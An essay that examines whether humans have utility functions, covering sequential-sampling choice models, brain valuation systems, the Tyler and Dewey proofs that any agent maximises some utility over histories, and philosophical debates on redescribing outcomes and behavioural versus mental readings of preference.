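She thinks there is a 60% chance of a hot day. The first stage uses ordinary expected utility. Tea is worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 200 = −40 and ice cream is worth −0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 500 = 100, so she always sells ice cream.

In the second stage, her attention shifts between picturing a hot day and picturing a cold one, with the hot day taking up, say, 60% of the time. Picturing a hot day favours ice cream by 500 − (−200) = 700. Picturing a cold day favours tea by 200 − (−500) = 700. If she acted on her first thought, she would choose tea 40% of the time.

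In the third stage, she adds up these amounts until one option leads by a required amount, called her *threshold*. The fourth stage lets one option start ahead. She sold tea last year, so in this example tea starts with a lead of 700.

If she has to decide quickly, she will settle for a small lead, say 1,400. A single thought of a cold day is then enough for tea to win, while thoughts of a hot day must outnumber thoughts of a cold one by three for ice cream to win. If she has plenty of time, she might wait for a lead of 3,500. The probabilities work out as follows:

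| Threshold | Average number of thoughts | Chooses tea | Chooses ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 3,500 | 21 | 18% | 82% |

For example, if she pictures a cold day once and then a hot day seven times, she chooses tea after the first thought with the low threshold and ice cream after the eighth with the high threshold.

In the remaining stages of the theory, early thoughts may count for more or less than later ones. As she gets closer to committing herself, she pays more attention to possible gains and losses, and her attention to losses rises faster. This could explain why people waver at the last moment. Each thought takes a certain amount of time, so the theory also predicts how long people take to decide.

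The stallholder usually chooses tea in a hurry and ice cream at leisure, so no fixed numbers for the two plans fit her usual choices in both cases, but the four utilities in her head never change. Sotala presented the theory as an alternative to utility functions, while Sripada cites it and its successors as evidence for a common currency. Sotala is right that her choices don't maximise a fixed utility function over her options, but she does use utilities to make them, as Sripada holds. Sotala also noticed that the 1993 theory keeps the payoffs fixed, and thought that they change in real people.

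A later version of the theory covers options with several features. Suppose an employer likes Ann for her personality and Bea for her work ethic, and chooses each half the time. Then Sue, who is much like Ann, also applies. Bea still wins when the employer thinks about work ethic, but Ann and Sue each win about half the time when the employer thinks about personality. Bea keeps her 50%, and Ann falls to about 25%. Experiments have found this pattern, and it rules out a fixed utility for each candidate with independent random errors of the usual kind. Sripada treats it as a decisive problem for standard expected utility theory, but a mixture of rankings of the sort that Regenwetter and colleagues tested fits it easily, with Bea first in half of the rankings and Ann or Sue first in the rest.

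### When valuation systems disagree

Many neuroscientists think several systems in the brain guide action. A *Pavlovian* system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food. A *habit* system (also called model-free) repeats actions that were rewarded before. A *goal-directed* system (also called model-based) predicts the results of each action and evaluates them.

In a 2012 LessWrong post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Luke Muehlhauser speculated that the goal-directed system might have a consistent utility function that the other two systems obscure. If so, people's choices would be inconsistent because these cruder systems interfere, and on reflection people might disown that influence.

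Sripada gives an example of such a conflict. The goal-directed system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system favors B without assigning values, so their outputs can't be compared. Sripada proposes that the brain estimates how much it gains by following each system, given the system's past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. Experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues support this. People relied more on the goal-directed system when more was at stake, but only in tasks where it made them more accurate.

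If the brain settles conflicts this way, a person may choose A when the stakes are high and B when she is tired, although neither system's preference has changed. No utility function over A and B alone fits both choices, even if the goal-directed system has one.

Muehlhauser's idea also requires the goal-directed system to be consistent, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Kahneman and Tversky's participants gave contradictory answers about gambles they had just read about, for which they had no habits to rely on. A built-in aversion to losses might explain some of those answers, but only if it affects people even when they are calmly answering questions about imaginary money.

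Even if one system turned out to be consistent, someone would still have to decide whether its values were the person's own. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a task in which children point at one of two trays, knowing they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two. A utility function fitted to their choices would rank two treats above five, which is presumably not what they want. Sotala also notes that wanting and liking depend on separate brain processes, so an addict can crave a drug without enjoying it. He tentatively sides with liking, because the values people care about most involve enjoyment and not just craving. Neural recordings could not show that he is right, because his reason is a view about which of a person's motives matter.

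## The proof that every computable agent maximises some utility function

The argument that humans must have a utility function takes any rule for acting and constructs a utility function that the rule maximises, so it doesn't depend on how brains work or what people choose. The function is always defined over histories rather than outcomes alone.

A weak version of the claim is easy to prove. If every history has the same utility, any behaviour maximises the utility function, as one of Tim Tyler's critics on LessWrong pointed out. The claim is interesting only if no behaviour other than the agent's maximises the function. Tyler and Daniel Dewey each gave a construction that comes close to meeting this condition.

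### Tyler's construction

Tyler starts with a program that models the agent, and wraps a second program around it. At each moment the second program does four things:

1. It passes the latest observations to the model and notes which action the model picks.
2. It lists all the actions available.
3. It gives the model's action utility 1 and every other action utility 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest utility.

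Write f for the agent function and h for the history so far. The utility of an action a is then

u(h, a) = 1 if a = f(h), and 0 otherwise.

Exactly one action has utility 1 at each moment, and it is the one the agent would take.

Tyler said that this covered even thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners. Another participant asked him several times to write down a thermostat's utility function, and Tyler left the conversation without doing so. It isn't hard. For a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C, the utilities are:

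| Temperature | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 20 °C or above | 0 | 1 |

A commenter objected that a decision rarely fixes the outcome, which also depends on what other people do. Tyler replied that an agent still takes only one action at a time. He was right about his function, since the numbers in the table don't depend on whether the room gets warmer.

### Dewey's construction

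Dewey assigned utilities to whole histories instead of single actions. Suppose the agent acts m times. Write aₖ for its k-th action and hₖ for everything it did and observed before that. Dewey's function is

U(h) = 1 if aₖ = f(hₖ) for every k from 1 to m, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent eats only two lunches, choosing jam at the first and then whichever spread it didn't have last time. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to jam followed by peanut butter and 0 to the other three possible histories.

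We can now prove that an agent that maximises the expected value of U acts exactly as the original agent does. Suppose all of the maximiser's actions so far have matched f. If it takes the action f(hₖ) and keeps following f, the history will have utility 1, whatever it observes. If it takes any other action, the history will have utility 0, whatever it does later. So it takes f(hₖ). No actions precede the first one, so the argument applies to it, then to the second, and so on up to the last.

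Tyler had conceded that his construction didn't show that humans maximise *expected* utility, but Dewey's function supplies the missing step. With that function, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that every action will match f. Following f makes that probability 1, so the agent maximises expected utility over histories.

Another commenter doubted that Tyler's numbers satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in any meaningful way. If we rank gambles over histories by the expected value of U, the ranking satisfies all four axioms, because every ranking by expected utility does. But the agent has never faced most of those gambles, so our ranking doesn't record its preferences. We also can't learn anything about the agent's beliefs from the construction, because following f is best whatever probabilities the agent assigns to future observations.

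The proof only works if histories record the agent's actions. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) instead defines utility over histories of the world's states. Suppose a woman always presses the left of two lift buttons that do the same thing, and the states don't record which one she pressed. Then no utility function over those states can give pressing the left button a higher utility than pressing the right one.

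### The draft and the published paper

Dewey presented the proof as bad news. In an appendix to his draft, he had argued that very intelligent agents built to maximise a reward signal would all misbehave in a characteristic way. He wanted a similar result for agents that maximise a utility function, which he called *O-maximisers*. He couldn't get one, because "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form", and a class that includes every possible agent has no characteristic behaviour.

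The proof seems to be only in the draft of Dewey's paper. The draft was already online in April 2011, when Tyler recommended it and copied out its abstract in a Usenet post with the same title, *Learning What to Value* (2011). A conference accepted the paper, and Dewey told LessWrong readers that he had to cut four pages. The published version, *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), fills six pages of the conference proceedings, and its abstract doesn't mention the proof. A participant in a later LessWrong thread noticed that a revised version leaves the proof out. Tyler, who was defending the proof in that thread, didn't dispute this.

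*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a fuller published version, proving that any policy is optimal for some reward function. It uses a standard machine learning setting in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The reward is 0 for any action that the policy sometimes takes in the current state, and −1 for any other action. The policy never incurs a penalty, so no policy can do better. This proof covers policies that depend only on the current state, but it covers every agent function if we count the whole history as the state.

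### The machine with three menus

In a 2012 comment thread, a LessWrong participant tried to refute Dewey's claim with a machine that sees one of three equally likely menus and makes one choice. It takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A.

The machine chooses in a circle, like the agent that took jam over honey, honey over peanut butter and peanut butter over jam, so no utilities for the letters alone fit its choices. Giving all three letters the same utility would make its choices optimal, but only in the weak sense that any other choices would be just as good. No utilities for the letters can give this machine a higher expected utility than one that makes the opposite choice from every menu, because both machines get each letter a third of the time.

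The numbers fit once we give a utility to each pair of a menu and a choice. There are six such pairs, and the first two rows of this table contain all six utilities, in brackets:

| | A or B | B or C | C or A | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | A (1) | B (1) | C (1) | 1 |
| Its opposite | B (0) | C (0) | A (0) | 0 |
| Takes A if possible, otherwise B | A (1) | B (1) | A (0) | 2/3 |

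Only the machine's choice from each menu gets a utility of 1. The particular numbers don't matter, as long as that choice has a higher utility than the alternative.

Tyler first replied that the participant hadn't specified the machine's behaviour, apparently thinking that the machine chose at random. The participant explained that only the menus were random. Tyler then said that a utility function should depend on what the agent senses and remembers, not just on what it chooses. But the participant had already agreed that utilities for menus and choices would work, and was only unsure whether Dewey's "outcomes" included the menu, so they did not disagree about the mathematics.

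The participant also complained that the construction turns an agent's mistakes into things it values, and Tyler didn't answer this. Suppose the machine owns A, and a trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a penny each time. If the machine follows its usual preferences, it ends up with A again and is three pence poorer. Dewey's function gives this history a utility of 1, and gives 0 to the history in which the machine keeps A and its money.

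### What happens after a mistake

Dewey's function has a flaw that matters if the agent ever breaks its rule. Suppose the shop has no jam on the first day, so the person in the lunch example has to take peanut butter. Her rule is then to have jam the next day. But the history already contains a mismatch, so its utility will be 0 whatever she does. A maximiser of Dewey's function would then be indifferent between the spreads, and might not follow her rule.

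We can repair this by scoring each action separately and adding up the scores. Let sₖ be 1 if the k-th action matches f and 0 if it doesn't, and let

S(h) = ½s₁ + ¼s₂ + ⅛s₃ + …

For the two lunches, the functions compare as follows:

| First lunch | Second lunch | Dewey's function | Added scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | Peanut butter | 1 | ¾ |
| Jam | Jam | 0 | ½ |
| Peanut butter | Jam | 0 | ¼ |
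| Peanut butter | Peanut butter | 0 | 0 |

After peanut butter on the first day, jam is worth more than a second day of peanut butter, as her rule requires. More generally, an agent that has made mistakes can still get every remaining point by following f. If it departs from f at some step, it loses that step's points and can't make them up later. So following f is the only best policy after every history.

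The score for each step is the utility Tyler gave to the action, so the repaired function is the sum of Tyler's utilities over time, with smaller weights for later actions. This is also a normal way to define an agent's goal. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 for the history at each time step, and discounts later steps by weights with a finite sum.

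The shrinking weights also keep the total finite if the agent never stops acting. For such agents, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some utility functions have no optimal policy. For example, a button might be worth 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses it on day n, and nothing if it never does. Whichever day the agent picks, the next day would be better, and never pressing the button earns nothing. The paper requires a form of continuity to rule out such cases. Dewey's function and the repaired one don't have this problem, because an agent that follows f gets the highest possible utility.

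### Agents that choose at random

So far the agent function has picked a single action for each history. Suppose instead that an agent takes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and that nothing in its history determines which. Whatever the utility function over histories, the agent's expected utility is

0.7 × (expected utility of taking A) + 0.3 × (expected utility of taking B).

If an agent chooses randomly between A and B, its expected utility is an average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both. If A has the higher expected utility, the agent would do better to take A every time. If A and B have the same expected utility, then always taking A, always taking B and tossing a fair coin are all as good as what the agent does, so the agent may be one of many maximisers but can't be the only one.

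*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same point in general terms. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the agent's actions, so there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that this also holds for a sequence of choices if the sequence and the sets of actions and observations are finite. One can find such a policy by working backwards from the last choice.

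We could make the 70–30 agent uniquely best by adding a bonus that depends on the probabilities themselves, such as a reward for being unpredictable. But the agent would then be maximising something other than the expected utility of its history.

This matters for humans because people often answer the same question differently when an experimenter repeats it. Tyler replied that "there's no such thing as an uncomputable random number generator in the real world". His reply holds for a computer's random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting number called a seed. Given the seed, the agent's choices are fixed, so both constructions apply.

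Tyler's construction doesn't work so well for quantum events. On the usual view, nothing that happens beforehand determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Tyler relied on the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But simulating a quantum process means reproducing the probabilities of its results, not predicting which result will occur. A program could therefore simulate the 70–30 agent without being able to predict its next action, and Tyler's construction requires that prediction.

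A better reply is to count the random event as one of the agent's observations. If an agent takes action A whenever a Geiger counter clicks, its action depends in a fixed way on what it observes, so the proof still applies. In a person, the event might be a random change in a nerve cell. If we count that change as one of her observations, which nobody would normally do, she has an agent function, and her utility function then depends on noise in her own brain.

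Linearity limits the claim in another way too. The proof shows that any one policy can be the best, but not that any *ranking* of policies fits a utility function. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two cafés a woman will visit, and she can have tea or coffee at either. She wants to plan on the same drink in both cafés, and doesn't mind which. Write V(tea, coffee) for the expected utility of planning on tea in the first café and coffee in the second. Because each café is equally likely,

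V(tea, tea) + V(coffee, coffee) = V(tea, coffee) + V(coffee, tea).

Both sides contain the same four utilities, one for each drink in each café. She would need both numbers on the left to be higher than both numbers on the right, which is impossible. Her preference is about what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and that isn't part of any history. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines a different small environment with four policies and finds that only six of 12 strict rankings fit any reward function.

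### What computability adds

Dewey's proof does not require the agent function to be computable. It also works for the uncomputable rule that picks jam or peanut butter depending on whether the program it is given will halt. Dewey's utility function assigns 1 to every history in which all the choices follow this rule. That function exists, although no program can compute it. Dewey therefore stated his result for all agents, while Tyler limited his to computable ones.

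Tyler's utility function is computable exactly when the agent function f is. If f is computable, a program can compute the utility of any finite history by running f before each action and comparing its output with the action taken. Conversely, if a program can compute the utility of every action, it can find f(h) by checking which action has utility 1. Tyler wanted computability so that he could build the maximiser.

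If the agent never stops acting, the choice between the two functions matters again. No program can finish reading an endless history, so computability needs a slightly different definition. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the standard one, under which a utility function is computable if a program can calculate the utility to within any given margin of error and then halt.

Dewey's function fails this test even when f is computable. However many actions have matched, the next one might not, so a program could never safely stop and answer 1. The repaired function passes, because the first n actions determine the total to within 1/2ⁿ. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) similarly proves that, for certain goals with no time limit, no single program can calculate how well every computable policy achieves them, because a policy may keep delaying the action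 that matters.

Computability can't replace the axioms for gambles. The machine with three menus is computable, since a three-line program could run it, but no utilities for A, B and C fit its choices. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild proves that an agent's preferences over gambles yield a utility function that a program can compute if they satisfy the usual axioms and are also computable. Computable here means roughly that, for any simple gamble, a program can list the gambles the agent ranks above it and those the agent ranks below it.

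The two sides also use "computable agent" differently. Lopez-Wild means an agent whose probabilities and utilities a program can compute, so such an agent has a utility function by definition. Tyler means an agent whose behaviour a program can reproduce. Arguing that humans are computable in Tyler's sense shows only that they have a utility function over histories.

### Whether humans are computable

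Tyler thought that humans are computable because, as far as anyone can tell, the whole universe is. Lopez-Wild also considers humans "most likely computable agents". He adds that if some current theories in cognitive science are right, people can only do what a program could do efficiently, which is a much tighter limit. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians understand things that no program could.

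Whether Penrose is right about mathematicians hardly matters for this proof. A person lives for a limited time, can distinguish only finitely many sights and sounds, and can make only finitely many noticeably different movements. If her responses are fixed, one could in principle list them all in a finite table, with one row for each history she might have. A program can look up the answer in any finite table, so her agent function is computable even if Penrose is right.

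The table would need more than 10³⁰ rows even for a person who made only 100 yes-or-no observations in her life. But computability theory sets no limits on time or memory, as Lopez-Wild notes, so the table's size is no objection to the proof.

It is more doubtful that a person has an agent function at all. She has one only if her past actions and observations determine what she does next. Alcohol, a stroke or lack of sleep can change what she does without reaching her through her senses. We can add them to the history, as we did with the random event in a nerve cell, but the more we add, the less the history resembles a record of what she observed and did.

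We can find a utility function for the life she actually lived without assuming that her brain is computable or deterministic. We take the record of what she did, choose any responses we like for situations she never faced, and apply Dewey's construction to the result. She will have maximised that function throughout her life. We need an agent function if the claim is also about what she would have done in other circumstances.

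## Whether the constructed utility function explains anything

Even people who accept the proof can object that the resulting utility function is useless. One of Tyler's critics on LessWrong called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. He always hits the bullseye, but we learn nothing about his aim. The critic said giving 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else is the same trick. The person doesn't use the numbers to choose, and nobody else can use them to predict the choice.

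### Tyler's replies

Tyler's program attaches utilities only after it has run a model of the agent to determine what the agent would do. The critic's first objection was that this makes the labelling "a uselessly spinning cog".

Tyler replied that a utility maximiser is anything that assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest, which his program does. The proof needs the labelling step because the program wouldn't be a maximiser without it. He was right about the definition. The labels also affect what the program does, since a bug that gave 1 to the wrong action would make the program take that action. But people don't contain this program. Tyler showed how to build a maximiser that behaves like a person, which doesn't show that people choose by maximising.

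If a programmer raises the value that the chess program puts on bishops when it scores positions, the program will play differently in thousands of positions, and we can say roughly how. It will be less willing to swap a bishop for a knight. Changing one number in the constructed function changes one action in one situation and leaves everything else as it was, so the numbers don't stand for anything that affects more than one choice.

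Anyone with a program that reproduces the agent can run it on tomorrow's situation today and get the utilities in advance, so the critic's further claim that they can only be worked out in hindsight isn't quite right. But the prediction then comes from the program, and the utilities add nothing to it.

Nobody has such a program for a human, so in practice we have only a record of what the person has done. Suppose a woman has taken jam over honey nine days in a row. If she has a fixed utility function over spreads, and isn't indifferent, she will take jam on the tenth day too. But a utility function over histories could assign 1 to taking jam on the tenth day or to taking honey, and either version fits the first nine days. We would still predict jam, but only because we think people tend to repeat themselves.

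In another thread, a LessWrong user who had offered the same construction conceded most of this. They had meant it only as a counterexample to the claim that human behaviour doesn't fit any utility function, and they thought that anyone trying to predict people could probably do better without one. The counterexample seems logically correct to me, as long as "utility function" includes functions over histories.

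Tyler wanted more than a counterexample. Sotala asked for a case in which wrapping a model in utilities had been useful. Tyler responded by describing the wrapping again and repeating that a framework covering every agent lets people apply general theorems and compare different kinds of agent.

We learn little by comparing agents' constructed utility functions. If one thermostat is set to 20 °C and another to 22 °C, their functions agree below 20 °C and from 22 °C upwards, and give opposite numbers in between. We could have learned that by comparing the settings. We can't compare a thermostat with a woman this way, because its histories consist of temperatures and hers consist of sights, sounds and much else, so no history has a number under both functions. A utility function over outcomes allows the comparison, because both can change the temperature of a room, and we can ask which temperatures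 each of them brings about.

General theorems about maximisers of utility over histories don't help much either, because they apply to every agent. Anything we learn about humans from them is also true of thermostats. Dewey had run into this problem in his draft, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah later used a similar point against the claim that advanced AI systems must pursue goals.

Tyler had a better answer to Sotala's complaint that a human utility function would be "insanely complex". The constructed function needs only a few lines of code on top of the simplest model of the agent. But it can't be much simpler than that model, because anyone who has the utilities can work out the actions from them. If some utility function describes people more briefly than a list of their actions does, this construction won't produce it.

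### Counting what a utility function rules out

We can measure how much content the claim "this person has a utility function" loses when the function may depend on more than outcomes. Suppose an experimenter offers a woman every pair from a list of n outcomes, once each, and she is never indifferent. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and she can answer each in two ways, so her answers can form 2^(n(n − 1)/2) different patterns. A utility function over the outcomes fits only the patterns that follow a ranking, and there are n! of these (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

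| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that follow a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

With three outcomes, a utility function rules out only the two circular patterns of answers. With ten, someone who answered by tossing a coin would have about one chance in 9.7 million of seeming to have a utility function. So if a person's 45 answers follow a ranking, we have learned something about her. We can also use the ranking to predict her other answers. An experimenter who picks the questions well needs at most 22 answers to work out the whole ranking, and can then predict the remaining 23 or more.

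If the utility depends on the menu as well as the outcome, there are 90 utilities to fill in, because ten outcomes make 45 menus of two. As with the three-menu machine, we can choose them to fit any of the 35 trillion patterns. Even after we have seen 44 answers, either answer to the 45th menu would fit.

A function of this kind does rule out her giving different answers to the same question. If the experimenter asks all 45 questions twice, there are 2⁹⁰ possible records, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷.

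| The utility may depend on | Records that some such function fits |
|---|---|
| The outcome | 3,628,800 |
| The outcome and the menu | about 35 trillion |
| The whole history | all 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

Tversky's first participant, who often answered the same question differently, would fail even the test for a function of the outcome and the menu.

These figures overstate how strict the usual theory is in practice, because a single slip can leave a person's choices fitting no ranking, and researchers normally allow for some error. Allowing for error weakens the claim that a person has a utility function over outcomes, but that claim still rules out most patterns of choice. The claim that she has one over histories rules out none, even without an allowance for error.

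### Maurice and the emptiness problem

Philosophers have argued about a version of this since at least 1991, when John Broome discussed a man called Maurice in the book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He denies that this is circular. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he really ranks four outcomes:

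1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

The story is believable, but anyone whose choices run in a circle can tell a similar one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes what Broome called the emptiness problem. If people may always split an outcome in two when their choices look circular, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. "Home, having turned down Rome" is available only when Rome is the alternative, so nobody can offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering, and no choice he makes could expose a cycle.

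Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered a variant that lets Maurice count the outcomes as different but requires him to be indifferent between them unless he has a good reason not to be. Either way, if avoiding looking cowardly isn't a good reason, Maurice's preferences are circular.

David Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Many decision theorists hold a moderate version of this view, that people may prefer anything as long as their preferences are consistent with one another. They can't accept Broome's rule, because it makes some preferences irrational in themselves. But Broome argued that without some such rule, consistency doesn't constrain the preferences that people can act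 on, and the moderate view becomes the view that people may prefer anything at all.

James Dreier replied in 1996 that the answer depends on what Maurice cares about. If Maurice chooses mountaineering over home because he cares about how mountaineering relates to staying at home, then the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes for him, whether or not anyone else approves. If he never noticed that his choices go in a circle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

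One can turn Dreier's idea into a test by asking Maurice to imagine the impossible choice between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome. Mamou objects that this test misses people who have the same circular preferences for another reason. A woman might love skiing, and love Rome even more, but get homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the outcome that differs depending on the alternative, so we learn nothing by asking about staying at home. We could ask her about every imaginary pair, but Mamou thinks this demands too much of her. Dreier's simpler question, whether she cares about what she is turning down, seems to handle her case well enough.

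### When the menu matters

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent by themselves. To judge whether they are consistent, we have to know something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest goes without fruit when there is one apple left in the basket, but takes that apple when there is a second one beside it. No fixed utilities for "this apple", "the other apple" and "nothing" fit both choices, because adding an apple she doesn't take has reversed her choice between the first apple and nothing. But she is only being polite, since taking the last apple is rude. Adding an option can also give the chooser information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves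 frog's legs, presumably because a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can also cook a good steak.

Mamou describes a version of Sen's example that produces a full circle. A guest picks one of two fruits and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one. Suppose three guests all choose like this, for different reasons:

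| Why she leaves the big apple for her host | Broome's rule | Dreier's rule | Constructed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't want her host to get the smaller one | Consistent | Consistent | Fits |
| On a whim, she dislikes taking the bigger of two apples | Circular | Consistent | Fits |
| No reason; she hadn't noticed the circle and doesn't care | Circular | Circular | Fits |

(The first row rests on the assumption that good manners are a good reason.) The three guests make identical choices, so, as Sen says, only something outside their choices can distinguish them. The constructed function can't distinguish them.

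Broome and Dreier disagree only about the guest with the whim. Broome may be right about whether she is rational, but Dreier's rule is better for deciding whether she has a utility function over outcomes, because an outcome can matter to her even if she has no good reason to care about it.

The polite guest's explanation can also be tested. If she cares about what her host gets, the outcomes are pairs such as "small apple for me, big apple for my host", and the three fruits make six such pairs. Someone else could set the pairs in advance and let her choose between any two of them, for example between a small apple for her with an orange for the host, and an orange for her with a big apple for the host. There are 15 such choices and 32,768 possible patterns of choices, of which only 720 follow a ranking. Describing the outcomes more finely makes her three original choices consistent, but it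 also adds 12 new choices that could show she is inconsistent.

If we describe her outcome instead as "the small apple, taken from a menu of two apples", we get no new choices to test, because that outcome can't appear on any other menu. The constructed function goes further by including her whole past in the description. The trouble with the function is that it uses details that never come up again, not that it describes outcomes in detail.

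Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, use Sen's cases as one of three tests of defending the axioms by redescribing outcomes. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, points out that people who offer counterexamples to expected utility usually assume that utility depends only on material goods, such as money or cake. He would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility, let utility depend on other things, and restrict the form of the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin think this would be "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and Schwarz grants that they may be right. On both approaches, a theory is informative about people only if it restricts the outcomes or the utility function.

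### A summary of choices or a state of mind

The standard for a good description also depends on what a utility function is supposed to be. On the *behavioural* reading, a woman's utility function is only a convenient summary of what she chooses or would choose. On the *mental* reading, it represents something in her mind that helps cause those choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend the mental reading and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists regard as real although nobody can observe them directly.

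In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) notes that philosophers usually favour the mental reading and economists the behavioural one. Okasha argues that the mental reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behavioural reading to say how they should choose.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) endorses two standard objections to the behavioural reading. One is that this reading makes explanations circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it". The other is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, hasn't shown a preference for wasabi.

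Defenders have answers to both. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that an explanation can work by showing how a large set of choices fits together, without naming a cause. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, when he wrote that a map of England explains the terrain even though mapmakers construct it from the terrain alone. On beliefs, Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to describe the options in a way that fits what the person believes about them, but thinks they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice.

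Thoma also argues, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), that fine-grained descriptions of outcomes count against the mental reading. In the paper's example, a woman drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to keep calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist can't simply rank coffee above tea, because that doesn't fit the second morning. The woman isn't indifferent either, since she would have made the same choices if her drink had been slightly harder to find. The theorist has to rank outcomes such as "tea before an important meeting", and eventually has to add the quality of the coffee, how much milk is left, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is in the room.

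Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to outcomes as detailed as these. On an ordinary morning the woman wants coffee and doesn't think about meetings. A few simple wants explain her behaviour, and the detailed ranking only records the choices they lead to. Thoma adds that the behavioural reading lets economists apply the same theory to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours.

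Beck replies that the woman doesn't have to be aware of a preference to have it. Her preference could be whatever mechanism in her makes her drink coffee on most days and tea before meetings. If we had only seen her on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we had seen. On Beck's view it would still be wrong, because it rules out the mechanism she actually has.

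This is a good reason not to identify her preferences with her past choices, but it is a weak objection to Thoma, who also counts what a person *would* choose. The coffee function is wrong on that reading too, since she would choose tea before a meeting. Daniel Hausman, who thinks preferences are people's overall comparisons between options, objects that including hypothetical choices means Thoma's reading is no longer purely behavioural. Saying what someone would choose if she believed she had certain options ascribes a disposition to her, and he thinks such a disposition is already a mental preference. He also thinks Thoma asks too much of the mental reading. Any usable description leaves something out, and a theorist who had allowed for meetings would still be surprised when the woman drank tea because of a sore throat.

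Beck's other objection bears more directly on the constructed function. Thoma's rule for describing options is to include a feature whenever the person would choose differently if she believed it was absent. Beck asks why that belief would change her choice unless she cared about the feature. If that is the only explanation, Thoma's rule implicitly relies on people's motives and comes close to Dreier's.

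### Who can accept the constructed function

Someone who takes the mental reading has to reject the constructed function as an account of humans, because it would require a woman to have an attitude to drinking tea on this particular morning after everything she has ever seen and done. If Thoma is right to doubt that people have attitudes to "coffee on a day without meetings", attitudes this specific are far less believable. Beck's looser version of the mental reading doesn't help. The claim that she has *some* constructed function rules out no mechanisms. A particular function that covers every possible situation rules out those that would respond differently from her in some situation, but her agent function rules out the same ones.

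On the behavioural reading, the constructed function is acceptable because it correctly describes what the agent does. But it has none of the advantages claimed for that reading. Vredenburgh wants a utility function to show how choices fit together, and the constructed function assigns a separate number to every history, none of which occurs twice. In Little's terms, it is a map of England as big as England. Thoma's rule would also remove most of the detail, since yesterday's weather doesn't belong in the description of the agent drinking tea if it makes no difference to whether she drinks it.

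That leaves advice about how to choose, for which Okasha thinks the behavioural reading is indispensable. On that reading, telling someone to maximise expected utility means telling her to keep her preferences in line with the axioms, which she can fail to do. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation theorems can neither tell us what utilities are nor show that people ought to maximise them. Even if they are wrong about theorems that require a person to satisfy the axioms, the constructed function is no use for giving advice, because a person maximises one whatever she does. A woman who pays a penny for each swap of fruit until she is back with the one she started with maximises her constructed function, and she would have maximised a different one if she had kept her money.

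## What can be proved when the utility function is restricted

The claim that every computable agent has a utility function is true for some restricted forms of the function and false for others. As before, a function counts as the agent's only if the agent's behaviour maximises it and no other behaviour does equally well.

### Rewards for single steps

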